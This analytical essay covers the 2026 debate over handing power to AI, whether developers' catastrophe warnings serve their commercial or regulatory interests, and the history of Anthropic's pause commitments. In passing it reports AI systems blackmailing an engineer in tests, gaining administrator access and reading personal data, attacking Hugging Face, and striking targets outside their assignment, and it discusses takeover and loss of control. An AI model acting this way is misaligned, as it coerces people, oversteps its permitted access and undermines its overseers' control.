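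The point about selection applies to AI too. An AI that seizes power is one whose training has failed, so the good behavior of today's models is weak evidence of how it would act. There is little evidence for comparing an AI takeover with a permanent dictatorship, because neither has happened. The comparison also depends on what a takeover means. If it means extinction, the question is whether permanent tyranny is worse than death, and Caplan thought it might be. If humans survive under AI rule, the question is whether an AI or a human dictator would treat them better.

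### The debate over handing power to AI

In late 2026, people in and around the AI companies began to argue openly about deliberately giving power to AI. Alexander had published an essay called "Against Against Handover" in October. According to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, he distinguished successionism, the view that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense, from handoverism, the view that humans might best serve their own interests by putting aligned AI in charge. He found handoverism plausible.

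*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) discusses a version of rule by AI called "God", in which people would first satisfy themselves that a godlike AI was fully aligned and then ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent, and when most of humanity would get to consent. An engineer at one of the large laboratories told her that he didn't prefer rule by AI, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence existed and thought it much better than everyone dying.

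Parekh reports her estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the laboratories holds some version of this view, as does a larger share of people in core roles inside them. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when she wrote, so this is an impression from conversations, not a survey result. She also points out that people who build a technology aren't necessarily good at predicting its effects.

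Handing power over to an AI would blur the line between the two dangers. An AI that nobody could check or remove would hold concentrated power, even if no human did. As long as it did what people wanted, this would not yet be loss of control, but they would have no way to correct it if it stopped. The handover itself could also be an exercise of concentrated power by humans, since a company that did it without asking anyone else would be making a momentous political decision for everyone.

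Leaders of AI companies joined the argument in November. On the 4th, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote that people should not cede control of the future to superintelligence, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*. On the 22nd, Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, published an essay against a handover, as Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026) reports. Three days later, the news site Axios reported that many people inside Anthropic believed humanity should eventually surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. A follow-up, republished by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), mentions an old Anthropic slide that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

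Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he held this view. In his reply, which appears in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared government by AI with autocracy, whose defenders have claimed for millennia that it makes faster and better decisions. He wrote that even if that were true, people should not give up legitimacy and self-determination for it. He said the opposition he had already expressed to AI companies usurping power also applied to a company that usurped power and gave it to an AI.

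That makes his own position clear but doesn't show what his employees think. Axios relied on anonymous sources, and the slide was several years old. However, Exame notes that Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) explored scenarios in which capable systems would distribute resources by criteria derived from human values. Amodei pointed to a different passage, in which AI helps citizens find common ground and leaves the political decisions to them.

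He also accused his rivals of repeating slogans about human control without building their products any differently. This is a fair challenge, because customers can hand many decisions to AI without anyone choosing to give up control. He thinks AI should drive cars and write whole programs where that is clearly beneficial. CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines* reports his view that governments, companies, individuals and society should share the decisions about how much autonomy to allow. But if firms delegate more and more because their competitors do, the result could look much like gradual disempowerment, even if every executive sincerely opposed a handover.

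OpenAI proposed a more specific limit on 30 November. In an essay quoted in Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company said that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. It therefore wants to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, though the limits could loosen as safety methods improve. This goes further than the usual hope that alignment will keep people in charge. A person who can't follow what a system is doing, or foresee what an instruction will lead to, isn't really directing it, even if it obeys every instruction.

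Mowshowitz praised the essay and shares its opposition to a handover, but he thinks that rejecting one isn't a plan. He argues that once a superintelligence exists, all the known alternatives look even worse in some way. Putting one company or government in charge of the system concentrates power, while giving everyone a superintelligence brings back misuse and racing. Amodei has suggested joint oversight by a group of democratic governments, arguing that a single government could abuse the technology as easily as a single company, but he admits that this would take years to arrange. Lovely objects that a legitimate democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such systems at all.

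Mowshowitz similarly thinks it would be "kind of insane" to keep trying to build a superintelligence if nobody knows what to do with even an aligned one. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and says in the same essay that it is imperative to keep building smarter AI.

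## The argument that warnings of catastrophe serve AI developers

A company that warns about losing control of the future while it builds smarter AI invites an obvious suspicion, which is that the warning is good for business. The usual argument for this goes as follows:

1. Warnings of catastrophe make voters and politicians want rules for AI.
2. Such rules cost new and small companies more, relative to their size, than they cost established ones.
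3. Established companies have more influence than anyone else over what the rules contain.
4. So warnings of catastrophe strengthen the established companies' control of the market.

Some critics then conclude that the warnings are false or exaggerated. This doesn't follow from the other steps, which are only about who gains from rules. Critics also need to argue that a speaker's motives are evidence of how dangerous AI is.

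Step 4 is also weaker than it may sound, because it is about market concentration and not concentrated power.

### Why a company might ask for rules

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that it is normal for companies to ask for rules they must pay to follow, and that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He listed four ways an industry might use the government's power to compel people, which no company has: to get subsidies, to keep out new rivals, to hold back substitutes for its products, and to fix prices. Subsidies are less attractive than they look because newcomers claim a share, whereas control over entry keeps newcomers out. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, which regulated American airlines, had not admitted a new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

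A rule with a respectable public purpose can also protect an industry from competitors. By the early 1930s every American state limited the size and weight of trucks, which were then taking short-distance freight from the railways. Heavy trucks damage roads, and Stigler found that states with better roads allowed heavier trucks. But the limits were also stricter where the average rail haul was short and trucks competed most with trains. Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station but only 7,000 if it served two or more. Road damage can't explain that difference, because the damage a load does to the road doesn't depend on how many stations the truck serves.

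Producers tend to win such contests because they are few and well organised, while consumers are many and poorly informed, as an essay in ProMarket (2021) explains. But producers don't get everything they want. Stigler noticed that small firms have more influence in politics than in the market. When the government rationed oil imports, the smallest refiners got quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they used, and the largest got 3.8%. He also accepted that some rules burden the industry, though he thought these were exceptional. An appraisal in ProMarket fifty years later listed overclaiming as the first weakness of Stigler's article.

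The economist Sam Peltzman has defended a more moderate version, summarised in Conversable Economist (2022), in which rules that do good on balance can still favour large firms. The second premise can therefore be true of a rule worth having. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective costs a great deal, and big drug companies can bear that cost more easily than small ones. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 was meant to make American banks safer, but its costs led many smaller banks to close.

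Stigler explained why an industry wants rules, but not why so many other people support them. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle offered an answer in *Bootleggers and Baptists*, drawing on his time reviewing regulations for the US government. He had expected companies to welcome his efforts to remove costly rules, but some feared he would succeed. He compared them to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally and support laws that close bars on Sundays because the bars are their competition. Baptists support the same laws because they disapprove of drinking. The two groups needn't cooperate or even like each other. Yandle thought that such alliances work best when the public already cares about the problem, as it did about alcohol. He later called this a "perhaps novel but crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

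The analogy with bootleggers and Baptists may be crude, but it separates two questions that people often confuse, whether alcohol is harmful and who profits from banning it. The bootleggers' profits don't show that alcohol is harmless, and they are no smaller because the Baptists are sincere.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a bootlegger ignores the law that closes the bars, while an AI developer that asks for regulation has to comply with it. The developer gains only if the regulation hurts its rivals more than it hurts the developer.

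### What the same bill does to firms of different sizes

Suppose a law requires tests, audits and reports that cost every AI company $10 million a year, whatever its size. That is 0.02% of revenue for a firm with revenue of $50 billion, but 20% for a firm with revenue of $50 million, which is probably more than the smaller firm's entire profit.

Legislators can deal with this by exempting firms whose revenue is below, say, $500 million. But a firm with revenue of $600 million would still pay about 1.7% of its revenue, more than 80 times the share that the largest firm pays. The exemption protects start-ups but leaves the burden on medium-sized companies, which may be the ones closest to challenging the leader. It also gives a firm just under the limit a reason not to grow, since crossing it would cost a firm with a 10% profit margin about a fifth of its profit.

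The largest firm also pays $10 million, so it may not come out ahead. Suppose it makes a 20% profit on its sales, and the law drives the $50 million firm out of business. If all of that firm's customers moved to the largest firm, it would earn an extra $10 million and only break even. The law pays off for the largest firm if it keeps out dozens of small rivals, or a single one that would have become big.

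A ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would remove a free substitute for the models that companies sell, even if complying with it cost little. Stigler's example of an industry trying to remove a substitute was butter producers, who wanted to suppress margarine. Several of the first people to accuse AI companies of regulatory capture were thinking mainly of open models rather than compliance costs.

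### Accusations of deliberate capture

In the most accusatory version of the argument, developers spread fear on purpose to get rules that hurt their rivals. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, made this charge in October 2023. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) quotes him telling an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies, which he didn't name, would rather not compete with open source, "so they're creating fear of AI leading to human extinction".

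Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were doing "massive corporate lobbying" and trying to capture the regulation of the industry, according to Tangermann in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. LeCun feared that a few companies would control AI, and he wanted AI systems to be open because he expected them to become the store of all human knowledge.

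Geoffrey Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger, and that this didn't fit the theory of a conspiracy by big companies. That is a good defense of his own motives but weak evidence about those of executives who stayed. LeCun had in any case accused Hinton and Bengio only of "inadvertently helping" those who wanted to ban open models. LeCun also had his employer's interests to consider, since Meta was releasing open-weight models at the time and such a ban would have hurt it.

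The accusation came back in October 2025, this time from the White House. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had published an essay saying he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). According to 404 Media, he also called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was advising President Trump on AI, responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a "frenzy" of state regulation, which he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

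Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge and claimed common ground with Vice President JD Vance, while the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). A company can agree with a government about most things and still profit from the rules it asks for, so agreement with the administration doesn't settle whether the charge is true.

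Sacks claimed both that state rules damage start-ups and that Anthropic intended this. The first claim could be true without the second. Intentions are hard to prove without internal documents, but Stigler's article suggests testing whether a cheaper rule would have achieved the stated purpose. The official reason for limiting oil imports was national defence. Stigler pointed out that a tariff would have served that purpose more cheaply, because the government, rather than the refiners, would have collected the money. If an AI company insists on an expensive safety rule and opposes a cheap one that works equally well, people have reason to suspect its motives.

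In *Anthropic Armageddon* (Washington Examiner, 2026), Eric Miller, a consultant on technology and regulation, applied the capture argument to Amodei's proposals. Amodei had written in June 2026 that the most powerful AI might come to resemble weaponizable nuclear material, and had called for the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. Miller objected that only wealthy companies could afford the tests, and that a ten-person start-up couldn't cope with complicated compliance rules.

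A ten-person start-up doesn't train frontier models, however, so a law about testing those models wouldn't apply to it directly. Miller's better point is that the law could hurt it indirectly, because many small firms build their products on free models trained by others. If the law kept those models off the market, the small firms would have to pay a company like Anthropic for access to its models. How much they would lose depends on whether the free models were kept off the market because they were dangerous or because nobody had paid to test them.

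### The mixed coalition

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) adapted Yandle's theory to AI. His Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI companies and protected it from start-ups and open source. He thinks the bootleggers usually get what they want, even when the Baptists are right. His main example is Dodd-Frank. Reformers wanted it to break up the too-big-to-fail banks, but those banks are now much larger.

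This version doesn't require anyone to lie, so Hinton's sincerity doesn't count against it. LeCun's remark that Hinton was inadvertently helping the companies also fits this version better than it fits deliberate capture. But Andreessen doesn't always keep the two groups apart. He also says that researchers who work on AI risk for a salary or a grant are probably bootleggers too. By that standard, nearly anyone with a job in AI is a bootlegger for one side or the other. Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, noted that Andreessen, who stands to become much richer if AI succeeds, never examines his own motives.

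Andreessen says that attacking people's motives isn't enough and that their arguments deserve an answer. He argues separately that AI has no goals of its own and so can't decide to kill anyone.

The coalition against regulation was mixed too. In autumn 2023, after President Biden signed an executive order on testing AI models, Andreessen's firm sent him a letter protesting it. The Press Herald reported that the signatories included the heads of the start-ups Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify. Garry Tan, who ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, warned against "onerous regulations only the largest firms can satisfy".

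This bears on the third premise. Taking part in policy discussions does give big companies influence over the rules, and the free-market R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* adds that lawmakers who lack expertise turn for help to the firms they mean to regulate. Microsoft's president had told Congress that he supported licences for AI, and requiring a licence is almost exactly what Stigler meant by control over entry. But Stigler's theory works best when the people who would lose from a rule are scattered and don't know how much they would lose. Here the potential losers included wealthy investors who understood the stakes and could write to the president within days. Altman said that he supported regulation of established companies with powerful models, and that governments should be careful not to damage competition.

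### Advertising by alarm

Warnings might also benefit a company even if they lead to no regulation. If a company says its product could overpower humanity, investors and customers may conclude that the product is extremely powerful. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, wrote in 2023 that big technology companies were using the belief in extinction to "promote their products". Andreessen suspects something similar of people who build AI and fear it, and he quotes John von Neumann's comment on Robert Oppenheimer's remorse over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

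This version of the argument does not use the first three premises. A company that used alarm as advertising would presumably prefer plenty of alarm and no regulation, so opposing a particular law doesn't show that a company isn't doing this.

The evidence that such advertising works is weak. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined the claim that talk of existential risk increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that warnings caused the growth. They think it more likely that ChatGPT both attracted the money and prompted the warnings. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so they are not neutral either. Their explanation is still the simpler one, though it doesn't rule out that the warnings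 excited particular investors.

### Distraction from present harms

Other critics think that warnings about the future draw attention away from harm that AI is doing now. Kayser-Bril (2026) makes this case in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that monitors automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with tobacco companies, whose executives met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence about smoking by asking for more research. He argues that AI companies do something new by flooding the debate with possible future harms, which make discrimination and deepfakes look small, rather than casting doubt on present harms.

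Kayser-Bril notes that executives who called for a moratorium in March 2023 didn't observe it themselves. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction statement and praised the voluntary rules that American companies had drawn up. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. He thinks it more likely that the executives saw how well the story worked and kept telling it than that they planned this at a secret meeting.

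The order of events fits his account, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the Commission's change of course. European governments also worried about falling behind in AI, and companies could lobby against the Act without mentioning extinction.

Kayser-Bril also wants something different from the critics who talk about capture. He regrets that Europe weakened its rules, whereas Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open source and Sacks complained of too much regulation. These critics can agree that warnings of catastrophe serve the companies but disagree about whether the warnings lead to rules that are too strict or too weak. Kayser-Bril's account contradicts the first premise, at least for Europe in 2023, because he says the warnings helped the companies avoid rules.

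Critics say warnings of catastrophe help AI developers either by producing regulation that favors them or by distracting lawmakers from regulating current products. Both claims could be right about different rules. An established developer might want strict conditions on future frontier models, which would burden its rivals, and few conditions on the products it sells today. But if critics treat every new law as capture and the absence of any law as distraction, no outcome could count as evidence against their argument. To make it testable, they have to specify which kind of rule they expect the warnings to produce.

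### Testing the distraction claim

Researchers can test part of the distraction claim directly by showing people warnings and seeing whether they care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three such experiments online with 10,800 participants. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, another 3,000 people (half of them British) in May, and 4,800 more Americans in June. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to suit the results.

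The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and the control group read no headlines. To keep the style uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how serious they would be.

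The alarming headlines raised participants' rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They didn't lower the rating of its capability to cause immediate harm, which rose by 0.18 in the first study and showed no clear change in the third. Participants considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophe regardless of what they had read.

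In the second study, however, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. After Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they were testing, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger third study found no such drop, and its estimate was slightly positive. The paper's title suggests that there is no distraction effect, but the evidence counts only against a large and consistent one. Hoes is more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she says that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of attention to present problems.

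The experiments also can't show what happens in a legislature. Participants read five headlines in a survey, not years of news coverage, and they could rate both dangers highly without having to choose between them. Legislators have limited time, so a committee that spends a month on extinction has a month less for discrimination, even if every member still thinks discrimination is serious. Company lobbyists may also influence the committee's agenda more than public opinion does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a September 2026 survey of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

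Swoboda and colleagues offer some evidence about politicians. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. Biden's executive order dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues also cite an earlier analysis that found organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as interest in existential risk grew. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible.

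These examples show that American politicians didn't abandon present harms, but not whether they would have done more about them if nobody had mentioned extinction. Kayser-Bril points out that an American government document from 2016 and a European one from 2021 didn't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI, and that leaders were talking about it by late 2023. This is evidence that leaders took up a new subject, but not that they dropped an old one. A better test would compare the hearings, staff and grants devoted to discrimination and fraud before and after the spring of 2023, and look for countries where the warnings attracted less attention.

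## Whether a developer's interest counts against its warning

Even if warnings of catastrophe bring developers money and favorable rules, we can't infer from this how dangerous AI is. People who call a company's warning self-serving may mean that the company gains from it, that the company doesn't believe it, or that it is false. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to collapse will profit if she believes him, but he may still be honest, and his profit doesn't affect the condition of the roof.

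Concluding that a warning is false because the developer giving it stands to gain is the genetic fallacy, which means judging a claim by its source and not by the reasons for it. Wilcox (2026), a software engineer writing for Blaze Media after Anthropic's stock market debut, comes close to this. He lists the company's commercial interests, lobbying and backers, and calls its warnings "sci-fi", but offers no argument that the dangers are unreal. He also cites an extreme test in which one of Anthropic's models tried to blackmail an engineer in 84% of runs. He presents this as a reason not to take lectures on responsibility from Anthropic, but it is also evidence for what the company has been warning about.

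Motives matter more when people have to take someone's word. A roofer who needs work might say a roof is rotten when it isn't, so the homeowner has reason to doubt him unless he shows her the rotten wood. Anyone can examine Amodei's argument that a ruler with an army of drones wouldn't need soldiers, but outsiders mostly can't check what an unreleased model does inside the company or how fast its successor is improving.

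### How much an interested warning is worth

Suppose a person thinks there is a 20% chance that a danger is real, and then hears a developer warn about it. The developer would be 90% likely to give the warning if the danger were real, and 60% likely to give it if there were no danger, because warnings are good for business. In 100 such cases, the danger would be real in 20, and the developer would warn in 18 of them. It would also warn in 48 of the other 80. Since 18 of the 66 warnings would be true, the person should now put the chance of danger at about 27%.

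A disinterested expert might warn less often than a developer, say with probability 0.6 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it were not. If 20 of 100 cases were dangerous, this expert would warn in 12 of them and in 8 of the 80 safe ones, so a warning would raise the chance of danger from 20% to 60%. A warning from someone who would warn equally often whether or not the danger was real would leave it at 20%.

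A developer's self-interest can make its warning worthless as evidence of danger, but it doesn't make the warning evidence of safety. That would require the developer to be more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was. This is possible, since a company that had found a real danger in its product might keep quiet, as tobacco companies did. But developers that publish evidence of their own models' misbehaviour don't fit this pattern well.

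The figures are invented, and people mainly argue about the 0.6. Sacks, who accused Anthropic of a strategy based on fear-mongering, would presumably put it close to 0.9. Albergotti (2025), who covers technology for the news site Semafor, would put it lower. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, he judged, after many years of weighing corporate claims, that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it".

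How much a developer's interest counts against its warning also depends on what the warning says. A company can call AI frightening whatever its models are doing, but it has little reason to invent an embarrassing failure. In the prospectus for its stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had reached real computer systems during safety tests, and that one had gained administrator access and read somebody's personal data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that Anthropic blamed a testing partner for leaving the internet connection on, and that it found no evidence of models deliberately trying to escape human oversight. The disclosure is more believable than a general warning, but less alarming.

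Anthropic told investors in the same document that AI could pose existential risks to humanity. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), which draws on an earlier draft, reports that few public companies, if any, had ever said such a thing. About 80 of the draft's 261 main pages dealt with risks, compared with 38 of 277 in the prospectus of Musk's SpaceX. This is weak evidence of sincerity, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz read the final version closely and thought that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company. That counts against the theory that its warnings are advertising, because a company that believed fear of extinction attracts money would have had reason to emphasize the danger while seeking more money than any company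 had ever raised in a listing.

### What remains without the developers' word

People feared losing control of machines long before any company could profit from saying so. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip human powers and should be expected to take control at some stage. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to intervene, so they had better be sure they had given it the purpose they really wanted. The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine cleverer than any human could design still better ones. He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

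None of them had an AI company to promote, and their argument shows that today's companies didn't invent the fear. But they had never seen anything like a modern AI system, so their argument doesn't rest on observations and is little help in judging how likely a catastrophe is.

Hinton and Bengio understand modern AI systems, and neither runs a frontier developer. But LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them for related work, thinks the fear of extinction is misplaced. Anyone who believes Hinton and Bengio because they are experts needs another reason to reject LeCun's view.

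Outside bodies have also examined some of the incidents of 2026. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an investigation of the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that an OpenAI model sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment in simulated tests. Hugging Face had reported the break-in itself, and a company whose business is sharing AI models had no obvious reason to invent one. So people don't have to trust the developers to believe that advanced models sometimes do serious things nobody asked for. They need further arguments to conclude that AI threatens a catastrophe, since no investigator has yet found a system that humans couldn't stop.

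These investigators still depend on the companies for access. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff at Anthropic's invitation. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

Sceptics reply that many of the supposedly separate voices are connected. Wilcox points out that Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round, worth $124 million, in 2021. Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter. Dustin Moskovitz, a Facebook co-founder and another early backer of Anthropic, helps fund the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which has placed reporters in newsrooms including the Guardian's. Wilcox also cites Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left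 Anthropic in September 2026 and said publicly that AI might kill everyone. Although the warning looked spontaneous, Wilcox says a communications firm was seeking interviews for Coxon and had also worked with people associated with Yudkowsky and Soares's institute.

Connections like these affect how many independent warnings there are, though a publicist doesn't make a warning insincere. Suppose the disinterested expert's warning in the earlier example has raised the estimated chance of danger to 60%. A second, equally reliable expert who reached the same conclusion independently would raise it to 90%, but one who only repeated the first would leave it at 60%. So people shouldn't count warnings from an investor, a charity he funds and a journalist the charity pays as three independent warnings.

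It is harder to argue that the money created the belief. Tallinn was funding work on existential risk years before Anthropic existed, so his fear probably led him to invest in it, though the investment now gives him a reason not to change his mind. Donations also can't explain what Turing said in 1951 or what happened to Hugging Face's servers.

### Why developers who fear AI keep building it

Many people apply a simpler test of sincerity and assume that developers who believed their own warnings would stop. In September 2026 Sacks asked why AI companies needed the government's approval to slow down, and Bolt (2026) wrote in the headline of *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* that they didn't need Washington's permission. Coxon had answered a similar question when he resigned. TheWrap quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI haven't absorbed how much is at stake. He thinks people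 at Anthropic have, but that they believe nobody else will act responsibly and so they must get there first.

His former colleagues face what economists call a collective-action problem, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but anyone who holds back alone loses. Imagine two developers, each deciding whether to pause. One of them sincerely fears a catastrophe and counts it as a loss of 100 points. It loses 10 points if it falls behind its rival and gains 10 if it gets ahead. It puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% if both continue, 18% if only one does, and 5% if both pause. Its expected results are then:

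| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pauses | −5 | −28 |
| Developer continues | −8 | −20 |

Suppose a developer fears an AI catastrophe but will pause only if its rival does. A developer that sees no danger and only cares about getting ahead will continue whatever the rival does. As long as the rival continues, the two behave the same way, so an observer can't tell from their behaviour which one is frightened.

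The offer of a joint pause should help distinguish a worried company from a complacent one. But a complacent company might also accept if it were in the lead and the pause would keep everyone else behind it.

The table also has a weak point, because it counts a catastrophe as only ten times as bad as falling behind. If it is more than fifty times as bad, the developer should pause alone, since even a two-point reduction in the risk is then worth more than its place in the race. Most people would say human extinction is far more than fifty times as bad as one company losing ground. So to justify continuing, a developer that fears extinction has to claim that stopping would do no good at all or would make things worse, not just that its rivals would carry on.

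Anthropic does make the stronger claim. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes its argument that if one developer paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Anthropic has also held from the beginning that safety research requires building advanced models, as Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* reported. If both claims are right, a unilateral pause would be a mistake however bad a catastrophe would be. But every developer can think of itself as the responsible one, and the argument is very convenient for a company that wants to keep selling AI.

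Some of those now trapped in the race also helped start it. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) mentions Amodei's pioneering role in OpenAI's GPT-3, the model that led to ChatGPT. The critical essay *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* describes how he came to see making language models bigger as perhaps the fastest path to human-level AI. This history is a reason to hold him partly responsible for the race, but not to think he is lying about where it leads.

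The commentator Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's employees are worried, but calls the company's mission hypocritical, because "if they're building AI, that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Albergotti also quotes Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. Miles thinks Anthropic is well placed to handle the problem, though it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence. Even if Shapira is right about the hypocrisy, Anthropic could still be right about the danger.

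### What Anthropic has promised and given up

Anthropic has made more specific promises than most of its rivals, so people can compare them with its actions. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, it committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out this commitment, which did not depend on what rivals were doing. Participants in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* later disagreed about whether such policies had ever implied that one company would pause alone.

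A small test came in February 2025, when safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. He delayed the release, a decision he called "painful", even though rivals were preparing new models and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025) relays this account from Bloomberg.

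Three months later Anthropic released a model that needed stricter protections. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of skipping a step it had promised in 2023, which was to define the next level of danger, including the warning signs to look for, before reaching the current one. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". Anthropic later pointed out that its current policy contained thresholds for the next level, though not the detailed warning signs.

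In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time in an interview quoted by Futurism that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", and that promises by one company made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that a board member preferred flexible responses to binding the company in advance. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that the company was worth about $4 billion when it made the promise, and argues that it gave the promise up once keeping it became expensive. Mowshowitz also regretted the change, but in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* he gave Anthropic credit for making it openly, writing that breaking a commitment officially is more honest than breaking it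 silently later.

Kaplan's reasoning is what the payoff table predicts for a sincere developer whose rivals won't stop, though a company that found its promise too burdensome could be expected to reason the same way. But people make binding promises for the occasions when they will be tempted to break them, and the competition that Anthropic gave as its reason was easy to foresee in 2023.

Since then Anthropic has twice reported slowing down on its own, which seems inconsistent with the idea that slowing down alone helps no one. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its model Mythos from February to June and had probably given up much of its lead. In November he announced a six-week training delay, which he called substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. He also promised that Anthropic would stop altogether if it came to believe that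 nobody could build AI safely.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in September that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. VandeHei and Allen (2026) say in *AI leaders beg* that some staff at OpenAI and Anthropic want to stop training new models entirely. If its own researchers' doubts aren't enough to make Anthropic stop, Amodei needs to explain what would be. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, found no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise when to stop, and then stop.

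Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. In Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the same blogger observes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see the training begin. Meanwhile, new versions of Claude went on sale ten days before the listing. He still believes that Anthropic postponed something, because it had already told investors so in October, in a prospectus where a false statement could have legal consequences. It also told them there that delays might reduce revenue and let competitors get ahead. A month later, much the same delay was described to the public as a commitment to safety, and both descriptions may be accurate.

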